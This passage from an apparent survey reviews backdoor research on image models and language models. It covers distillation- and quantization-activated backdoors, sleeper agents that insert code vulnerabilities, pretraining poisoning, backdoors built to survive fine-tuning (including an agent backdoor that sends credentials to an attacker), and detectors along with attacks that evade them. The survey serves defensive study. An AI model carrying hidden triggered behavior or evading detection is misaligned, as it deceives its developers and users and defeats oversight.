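Other attackers simulate distillation while they train the teacher. In ADBA, the first such attack, the attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjusts both the teacher and the trigger until the student inherits the backdoor. Wang and Zhao (2025) argue in *BackWeak* that the optimized triggers in ADBA and similar attacks are strong enough to fool clean models, so some of the student's ASR may come from the trigger alone rather than from an inherited backdoor.

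Wang and Zhao's own attack starts with a trigger that has almost no effect on a clean model. The attacker fine-tunes a clean teacher with this trigger at a very low learning rate, so each weight update is small. They suggest that this ties the backdoor to the normal task, so that even the teacher's outputs on clean images carry traces of it. The attack had high success rates in students with various architectures, although the attacker had not simulated distillation and did not know which images the victim would use.

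A backdoor can also stay inactive in the teacher and appear only in the student. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, created such an attack, called SCAR. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$\ell(f_W(x),y)+\alpha\,\ell(f_W(T(x)),y)+\beta\,\ell(f_{W'}(x),y)+\gamma\,\ell(f_{W'}(T(x)),y_t)$$

where $W$ are the teacher's weights and $W'$ are the weights of a simulated student that learns from the teacher on clean images. The first three terms reward correct answers from the teacher on all images and from the student on clean ones. The last term rewards the student for giving triggered images the target label $y_t$. Each time the teacher changes, the student it would produce changes too, and the attacker has to account for this when adjusting $W$.

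The finished teacher labels triggered images correctly, so there is little evidence of the backdoor to detect. In experiments with several datasets, networks and distillation methods, SCAR evaded detectors and the backdoor became active in the students. The researchers recommend testing every student, even if its teacher has passed inspection. Wang and Zhao's objection also applies here. If SCAR's trigger can fool ordinary models, the attacker may mainly have trained the teacher to resist the trigger, leaving the student as vulnerable as any other model.

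Distillation from a clean teacher can also produce a backdoored student. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker alters some of the distillation images so that the teacher assigns them to the target class, then adds the trigger to them. The student learns to associate the trigger with that class, while the teacher stays unchanged. The attack worked with 10% of the distillation images poisoned.

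### Backdoors that appear after compression

Quantization makes a model smaller and faster by storing each weight with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32. With 8 bits, a weight can have only 256 values. If those values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are about 0.008 apart, and rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.004. These small changes affect millions of weights, and an attacker can predict them. Many full-precision models round to the same 8-bit model, so the attacker can choose one that behaves well before rounding and has a backdoor afterward. The goal is the same as in SCAR's formula, with $W'$ as the rounded weights.

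*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an early quantization-activated backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. An ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.9% at full precision. The quantization-activated backdoor was inactive at full precision, but its ASR rose above 90% when the weights were reduced to 8 bits. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain threat, since a platform may check the full-precision model before a user compresses it.

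Quantization can replace the trigger. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) created models that misclassify ordinary images once someone has quantized them. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 85% to 87% of images when the victim used the quantization method the attacker had expected. When the victim used a different method, the rate was as high as 83.6%, but it fell to 45.3% in one combination of methods.

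*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that most evaluations of backdoor defenses use full-precision models, although users often run quantized ones. The same approach could work with pruning or any other compression step the attacker can imitate during training. A detector would then have to examine the compressed model, because the published version may give correct answers even when the trigger is present.

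## 2024 to 2026: Backdoors in language models that survive further training

A language model usually goes through several rounds of training before anyone uses it. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Companies that download the result often fine-tune it again. A backdoor planted early has to survive all the later rounds.

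### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which most later work on persistence cites, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive safety training. They fine-tuned language models to insert security vulnerabilities into code when a trigger was present, then gave the models safety training, including reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, which here meant helpful, honest and harmless answers. The backdoors remained active, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. In one configuration, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after safety training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

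The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it assumed an attacker with a lot of access. All the poisoning happened after pretraining, in a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker could get access at that stage. The setup is closer to an attacker who trains a model and hands it over than to one who can only post text on the web.

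### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who could influence a model only through its training data. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which came from the attacker. The attacker did not know how the developer would format conversations or post-train the model. The researchers post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

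They planted three backdoors in separate models. The first made the model produce gibberish, and after post-training it still worked on up to 100% of prompts. It had a measurable effect even when the attacker supplied only 0.001% of the tokens. The second, which also persisted, made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the trigger made the 7-billion-parameter model write incoherent text instead. A possible reason is that safety training opposes this backdoor by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, while no example teaches it what to do when the gibberish trigger appears.

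Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as having "persisted" if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which could fall far short of a high attack success rate (ASR).

For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% would be a billion tokens of malicious text. An attacker may need far less, according to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, while 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poison rate was

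$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

These measurements come from the end of pretraining, before any safety training. To study persistence, Souly and colleagues gave a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switches its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. All three versions started with an ASR near 100%, so the initial ASR did not predict how long each backdoor would last. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three versions, the researchers drew no conclusion about which way of mixing makes a backdoor last longest.

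### Why clean training erases some backdoors and not others

A short calculation shows what an attacker should aim for to make a backdoor persist. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's response to triggered inputs. Its gradient $g_{\text{bd}}$ lists how fast this loss rises as each weight increases. If the weights change by small amounts, listed in $d$, the backdoor loss changes by about $g_{\text{bd}}\cdot d$, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

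The owner trains on clean data, which has its own loss and its own gradient $g_{\text{cl}}$. One step of size $\eta$ moves the weights against that gradient, so $d = -\eta\,g_{\text{cl}}$. Substituting this gives

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\,g_{\text{cl}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{cl}}$$

A clean training step strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their product is positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions.

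Suppose a model has two weights, a step size of 0.01 and a clean gradient of (3, 1). Its backdoor loss is 0.10, which means that it gives the malicious response a probability of about 90%. If the backdoor gradient is (−1, 1), its dot product with the clean gradient is −3 + 1 = −2, so one training step raises the backdoor loss by 0.02 to 0.12 and lowers the probability to 89%. If the backdoor gradient is (1, 1), the dot product is 4, so the step lowers the loss by 0.04 to 0.06 and raises the probability to 94%, even though the owner used no triggered examples.

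The backdoor's initial strength also matters. When the model is almost certain to give the malicious response, $g_{\text{bd}}$ is close to zero, so clean training that opposes the backdoor makes slow progress at first. Suppose each step raises the backdoor loss by 1% of its current value. A loss of 0.00002 would take about 1,050 steps to reach 0.7, where the malicious response has a probability of one half. A loss of 0.0000006 would take about 1,400 steps. Zhan and colleagues measured losses close to these two starting values in a 7-billion-parameter model before and after they strengthened its backdoor.

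They also checked both factors by making many versions of one backdoored model and fine-tuning each on clean data. Among versions whose gradients agreed with clean training to a similar degree, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors up to 95% for the strongest. Among versions of similar strength, the ASR generally rose with gradient agreement. The experiment could not fully separate the two factors. The formula also describes a single step, while fine-tuning took thousands, and the gradients change during training.

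### P-Trojan

P-Trojan, an attack from December 2025, searches for a trigger whose gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of an ordinary task. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) used classifying movie reviews as the ordinary task, and their backdoor made the model refuse to answer. They scored the similarity between gradients on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a trigger made of rare words scored 0.20, and fine-tuning on clean reviews cut its attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 70%. The P-Trojan trigger scored 0.60 and kept an ASR of 100%.

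Optimizing a trigger only for a high initial ASR was not enough to make the backdoor survive clean fine-tuning. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning cut that trigger's ASR from 100% to 4%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%.

The user in these experiments then trained the models on math and programming problems mixed with clean movie reviews, a common way to keep a model from forgetting an old skill. P-Trojan still had an ASR of 99% or 100% in all three models tested. Without the reviews, the ASR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81%.

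Backdoors can also persist without being optimized for gradient agreement. BadEdit, which rewrites selected weights, kept nearly all of its initial ASR in the two larger models, but that initial ASR was only about 50%. All the models in the study were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### PersistBD

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested whether backdoors persist in larger models that work as software-engineering agents, which read code, run commands and fix bugs. Their backdoored agent sends a file of credentials to the attacker when it reads a certain comment in the code. The attacker supplies the model to a developer who is unaware of the backdoor. The developer fine-tunes it on successful bug fixes and then applies RL that rewards solving the task.

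PersistBD trains an ordinary backdoored model further before release. This training strengthens the response to the trigger, preserves normal behavior and aligns the backdoor's gradient with the gradient of clean training. The attacker lacks the developer's data and so estimates the clean gradient from other examples of the same kind of task. The measure of alignment changed from negative to positive in all three models tested.

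The ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 100% at the start. The table shows the ASR after each stage of the developer's training.

| Parameters | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
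| 30 billion | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but RL removed almost none of what was left. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is one input. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the ordinary backdoor's ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during RL. Zhan and colleagues could not explain the increase or say whether it would happen again.

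RL may have preserved the backdoor because it changed the model less. The developer made 3,000 updates during fine-tuning but only 150 during RL, with a learning rate one hundredth as large. The experiment therefore does not show that RL is inherently less likely than fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

A developer who compared the backdoored 30-billion-parameter model with its published scores would probably reject it. The clean model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks, but planting the ordinary backdoor reduced this to 20, before PersistBD was applied. In the 7-billion-parameter model, PersistBD caused the released agent to run the malicious command on about 5% of inputs without the trigger, which might also reveal the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues saw no such false triggers after the developer's training.

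More fine-tuning can help the defender if the data is new. When Zhan and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor on the same examples, its ASR fell only from 20% to about 16%. Training on examples the model had not seen brought it down to 2%. The two runs also differed in length and in the kind of examples, so the new data may not account for the whole difference. Zhan and colleagues did not report this test for PersistBD.

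They also adapted P-Trojan to their agents. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data overlapped slightly, the ASR after fine-tuning was 40% for the ordinary backdoor, 52% for P-Trojan, and 80% for PersistBD. Combining P-Trojan with PersistBD raised it to 100%. On its own, P-Trojan did not match its near-perfect results on movie reviews.

### Removal when the defender knows the trigger

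A defender who knows the trigger can use exact purification, the repair that held up best in image models. For a language model, this means training on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared this training with NEEDLE, a new method that edits the weights directly.

NEEDLE runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages its latent representations in each case. The difference between the averages gives a backdoor direction $b$. If $W$ is a matrix of weights that adds to the representation, the defender could stop it from writing anything along $b$. But $b$ overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so this would also damage refusals. NEEDLE therefore takes $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside those refusal directions, and sets

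$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

The new weights produce no output along $b$, because $b^\top u = \|u\|^2$ and the two terms cancel. Their output along the refusal directions stays the same, because $u$ has no component there. A second, smaller correction offsets the effect of edits in earlier layers on later ones.

In one test, removing $b$ without protecting refusals increased the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for NEEDLE. In 4-billion-parameter models, NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate across six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% for Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% for Qwen. General abilities fell by less than 1% on average.

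Training on prompts with the trigger left an average ASR of about 29% in both models. The ASR was at most 1% for backdoors that produced an insult or a refusal, but between 84% and 92% for backdoors that inserted a secret key into code. Kim and colleagues had used general instructions for the training, while NEEDLE estimated its direction for the code backdoors from coding prompts, so some of NEEDLE's advantage may come from better-matched data.

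NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, because the behavior it has to remove resembles the behavior it protects. The highest attack success rate (ASR) for these backdoors was 15.5%. Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE against established attacks, not one designed to beat it. An adaptive attacker could try to increase the overlap with refusal or spread the backdoor over several directions.

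A low ASR can mislead even a defender who has the right trigger. One way to remove a backdoor from a text classifier is gradient ascent, which trains the model to avoid the attacker's label on triggered inputs. Each step lowers that label's score and raises the others, and the most probable of the others rise the most. Suppose the classifier gives a triggered sports story a probability of 90% for "business", the attacker's target, 7% for "world" and 2% for "sports". Gradient ascent raises "world" more than "sports", so the model may end up answering "world", which is also wrong. The ASR would then be zero even though the trigger still controlled the output.

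Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. They don't need to know the trigger in advance, but they need the poisoned dataset because they estimate the trigger from suspicious training examples. They compared accuracy on triggered inputs with that of a model retrained on clean data. Their method came closer to the retrained model than the best alternative in 30 of 45 settings. In its worst result, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, a Mistral model was still 31.7 percentage points less accurate than the retrained one. They tested three standard attacks and left adaptive ones to future work.

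### Removal when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still train the model to resist a wide range of internal disturbances. BEEAR, a form of latent adversarial training, searches for changes to the model's representation of a prompt that cause harmful answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite them. I-BAU had earlier done something similar with changes to an image's pixels. CROW instead trains the model so that its representations change more smoothly from layer to layer.

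Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* that the defender plant a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender chooses, and then train it away. They found that different backdoors with the same purpose change a model's representations in similar ways, especially in the middle and later layers, so removing the dummy backdoor might also disable the attacker's.

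They tested this on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate for three kinds of trigger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Defense | Inserted string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
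| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The method also worked on triggers very different in form from the dummy trigger, which was an inserted word. It barely changed the quality of the model's ordinary answers. BEEAR had a low ASR in the first column, but it reduced the quality score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

Results for these defenses vary with the model and attack. In tests by Kim and colleagues, CROW reduced the average ASR to 5.0% in the Gemma model, but it also reduced general abilities by 14.8% and increased harmful answers by 19.8 percentage points. In the Qwen model, the average ASR was still 63.3% after CROW. Neither comparison included an attack designed against CROW, and the tests of BEEAR included none designed against BEEAR.

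The dummy backdoor requires the defender to know what the attacker wants, though not the trigger. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that produced insults, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor that produced harmful answers. A defender could plant several dummies for different purposes, but this would take more computation and might harm the model. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they suggest that an attacker might look for a backdoor that changes the model's representations differently from the dummy.

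In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that removing one backdoor can sometimes suppress another with a different purpose. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, including ones that switched its output to French or German, changed the letter case or produced a fixed sentence. They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no such effect.

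Removing one backdoor also weakened backdoors planted at a different stage of training. The Gaperon models' developers had deliberately planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues later added a lowercase backdoor. Removing the lowercase backdoor weakened the French and German ones, and removing one of those two disabled the other.

But the two fixed-sentence backdoors survived almost every attempt to remove something else. To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changed different parts of the model when a given trigger was present. A removal usually also removed another backdoor only if it changed the model in a similar pattern to removing that backdoor directly.

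All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words in a row, so the model may have learned, in part, to ignore any such sequence. The method could do worse against triggers based on writing style or sentence structure. Bouger and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they point out that an attacker could use their findings to design a backdoor that can be removed only by changes a defender is unlikely to make.

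## 2024 to 2026: Backdoor detectors for language models and attackers who know them

The best removal methods for language models need some knowledge of the trigger or of the attacker's goal. Someone who downloads a model usually has neither and would first like to know whether there is a backdoor at all. Neural Cleanse answers this for images by searching for the trigger, but text makes the search much harder. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000, so the number of possible four-token triggers is

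$$50{,}000^4 \approx 6 \times 10^{18}$$

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in a public competition to recover triggers from language models, gradient-based searches did about as well as picking sentences at random. The strongest detectors therefore used the 2018 approach again, looking for side effects of the backdoor.

### Probes for sleeper agents

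In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic published a run-time detector for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. It is a linear probe, which measures how far a latent representation points in a chosen direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one representation from the other. The score of a new prompt $x$ is

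$$s(x) = (h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}})\cdot h(x)$$

where $h$ is the representation of the last token in a middle layer. The probe gives its score before the model has written a word of its answer.

This single question gave an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than one that does not, so guessing would give 50%. Similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents tested, which differed in size, trigger, training method and hidden behavior. The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor. The researchers built it without triggered prompts or examples of the bad behavior.

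Anthropic's further tests suggest that the backdoor was unusually easy to detect. Probes built from simple factual questions, each paired with a true and a false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, though a defender could not have identified it without triggered prompts. The model's representations of coding questions differed most by whether it was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warned that the backdoor's visibility might be an artifact of how the researchers had inserted it. None of the tests included a model trained to evade the probe.

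A probe also works only when the trigger is present. It can be used to block a triggered prompt, but a buyer can't use it to find out beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

A team at Microsoft tried to recover the trigger before anyone uses it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner uses this to narrow the search:

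1. It prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format and no actual question. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of its training data, and these match the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones.
2. It picks out strings that stand out in the fragments.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

The scoring relies on two signals. The first is attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The second is the entropy of the model's output, a signal STRIP had used for images. A request for a poem has many possible continuations, but a trigger that always produces the same reply leaves only one, so entropy drops sharply. Microsoft also reports that part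 of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and that a single token is enough in some models, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase.

The scanner needs no training or gradients, and Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms, which Khilar treats as the standard for other methods. The lack of false alarms is stronger evidence if the test included many clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 13.

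Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It needs the model's weights, so it can't test a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. A backdoor that inserts insecure code can do so in many ways, which makes its trigger harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer planted to identify their own model. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a larger defense.

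Two later studies tested the memorization step separately. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a Voldemort quote whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it.

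Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 texts from each of several backdoored models and ranked about 72,600 tokens by how much more often they appeared in these texts than in texts from the original model. The highest-ranked trigger token came 2,950th, and it belonged to a backdoor with a fixed reply, the kind the scanner works best on.

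Neither study ran the full scanner, which samples in 510 different ways, according to Khilar, and then scores the candidates. The Harry Potter trigger is also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no single phrase to memorize. Still, the results show that memorized triggers don't always appear in a simple sample, and the scanner can't score a trigger that doesn't appear.

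Triggers based on meaning are difficult for other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers, assuming the defender already knows the hidden behavior. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their own detector with such triggers in mind. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to copy the suspect's latent representations on ordinary prompts. The copy never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the backdoor. For a new prompt $x$, they add up the remaining differences over all layers $l$:

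$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|$$

Prompts that resemble the trigger also score high. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the one about Harry Potter scored highest, although its prompts did not activate the backdoor. A defender who saw this could investigate further. This approach works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

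They also tested an evasion attack by training the suspect model to keep its representations close to those of the clean model. This weakened the backdoor, and they concluded that an attacker could not evade the method without sacrificing the behavior. But in one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group had dropped to 31st place. An auditor who checked only the first ten groups would have missed that clue. The test covered a single backdoor, and the researchers call it preliminary.

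### Reading the trigger from the weights

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, so the defender can compare them with the original. In November 2026, Khilar showed that this comparison can reveal part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it.

The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a word must have changed the weights that process that word. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and let $x_k$ be the representation of token $k$ as it reaches that matrix, measured in the original model. The size of $\Delta W x_k$ shows how much the fine-tuning changed the model's response to the token. Khilar averages this over the matrices in one part of a layer:

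$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{\mathcal{M}} \|\Delta W\,x_k\|$$

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone fails, because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens a great deal whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the token's mean and standard deviation among the clean models. Suppose one token has a score of 5.5 in the suspect, compared with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Its $z$ is only 0.5. Another token with a score of 2.6, a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a $z$ of 6 and looks much more suspicious. The method takes each token's highest $z$ over several early parts of the network and reports the token that comes first.

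The test models answered questions about capital cities, but when the trigger was present, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but had no effect, so that noticing an unusual phrase would not be enough to find the trigger. Khilar fixed every detail of the method before applying it to 14 new backdoored models. In all 14, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. The 14 successes are not fully independent, because the models used only six different trigger phrases, with two or three training runs for each.

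Khilar then attacked the method. The first attacks avoided changing the earliest layers, but the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models. It found the trigger in 10 of 12 models when the attacker also disguised those layers by training them on clean data. But when the attacker kept the backdoor out of every layer the method examines and filled those layers with harmless changes, the method failed on all 16 models. One type of filler destroyed half of the backdoors, while random noise destroyed none.

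The most damaging attacker added the detector's statistic to the training loss, as earlier attackers had done with image models. The detector had recovered both triggers tested, but after this change it recovered neither at any of four penalty strengths. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%.

In each of the eight penalized models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the network's ten parts, but a different token had the highest score overall. A defender who listed the top candidate from each part would have had a trigger token on the list for all eight models. Khilar doesn't offer this as a defense because nobody has measured how often it would flag a clean model. An attacker could also adapt to the longer list.

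The experiment also shows that testing a detector on models fine-tuned in the same way can hide false alarms. Khilar's detector, which uses the highest $z$ to decide whether a model has a backdoor, flagged no clean models when all were fine-tuned the same way. When Khilar fine-tuned some at a quarter of the usual learning rate, it flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed the false alarms, and the detector still missed no backdoors, but a defender rarely knows how someone else trained a model.

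### Comparing outputs, representations and weights

Khilar's method is a form of model diffing, which looks for what fine-tuning changed in a model. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods on the same backdoored models. Earlier studies had tested the methods on different kinds of fine-tuned models, not all backdoored, and had scored the methods differently. Petrowitsch's team put five backdoors into copies of one 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model produce a fixed insult, two made it mention whales in its answers, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it express a negative view of Elon Musk. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the topic of the conversation.

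Every method produced a ranked list of tokens, and the score was the position of a word that describes the hidden behavior, such as "whale". The methods look in different places:

- Diff Mining compares outputs. It counts which tokens the fine-tuned model considers more likely than the original does when both read ordinary text.
- The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares average latent representations on ordinary text and translates the difference into tokens.
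- The weight method finds the main directions in which the changed weights push the model's representations, and translates those into tokens.

The best version of the weight method estimates how each direction would affect the final output before translating it. It put a relevant word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker could defeat either kind of comparison. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word for one of the whale backdoors, using the most accurate version of each method.

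| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on clean text | Neurons reordered | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining (outputs) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| ADL (representations) | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight method | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

In the second column of results, the attacker penalized the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. Without this penalty, the backdoored model never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but it made whale words slightly more likely, and Diff Mining and ADL depend on that increase. The penalty did not affect the weight method because the weights still had to contain the behavior.

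The last two columns show evasions aimed at the weights. One reorders the network's internal neurons and rearranges the connections to match, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Subtracting the original weights then compares unrelated neurons and yields mostly noise. The other evasion trains only the matrices that read a layer's input, which this method does not examine. Neither evasion affects a comparison of outputs.

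Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, because no single method resists both kinds of attack. This would catch an attacker who prepared for only one kind, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who prepared for both, since the two evasions can be combined. Reordering the neurons leaves every output unchanged, so a model trained to leave no trace on clean text would still leave none. A defender might undo the reordering by matching each neuron with the most similar one in the original model, but that wouldn't help if the attacker had trained only the input-reading weights.

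Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. If two detectors each flag 5% of clean models and their mistakes are unrelated, a defender who acts on a flag from either one will wrongly suspect almost 10% of clean models.

Even without evasion, these methods were incomplete detectors. The score requires knowing which word to look for, and a real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list of unrelated tokens. The penalty in the first evasion likewise covered only words the attacker expected an auditor to look for, so other words might still reveal the behavior. To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A new method for finding triggers ranked the correct one first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in the controls. The method detected text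 the model had learned to read, whether or not that text changed its behavior, so an auditor would need to test each candidate on the model.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), an independent benchmark, tested a range of detection techniques on several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

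It is also unclear whether the November results apply to the models people use. Khilar's largest model had half a billion parameters, and Petrowitsch and colleagues used one with four billion. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion, and the TrojAI program also found that weight analysis works less well on larger models. In both November studies, poisoned examples made up at least an eighth of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tuning run with little poison, most of the change in the weights would come from the legitimate data, which could mask the backdoor even if the attacker did not try to hide it.

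### Poisoned data that looks harmless on its own

A developer can try to avoid all this by screening the training data, for example by fine-tuning a model on a suspicious batch and checking what the model learns. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can give the wrong answer, because some poisoned data has almost no effect until someone adds clean data to it.

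Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even when they are unrelated to the trait. They told an 8-billion-parameter model to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. Its answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on both sets, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt contained the name, and none when it didn't.

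The clean lists mattered because they contain the number task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always appear together, so the model can associate German with either one. The task is a much larger part of each example than the name, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. The trait then doesn't show on ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists. Longer training does not explain the difference, because the poisoned lists alone had no effect even after the same number of training steps. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, the model still answered in German at most 4% of the time.

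Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

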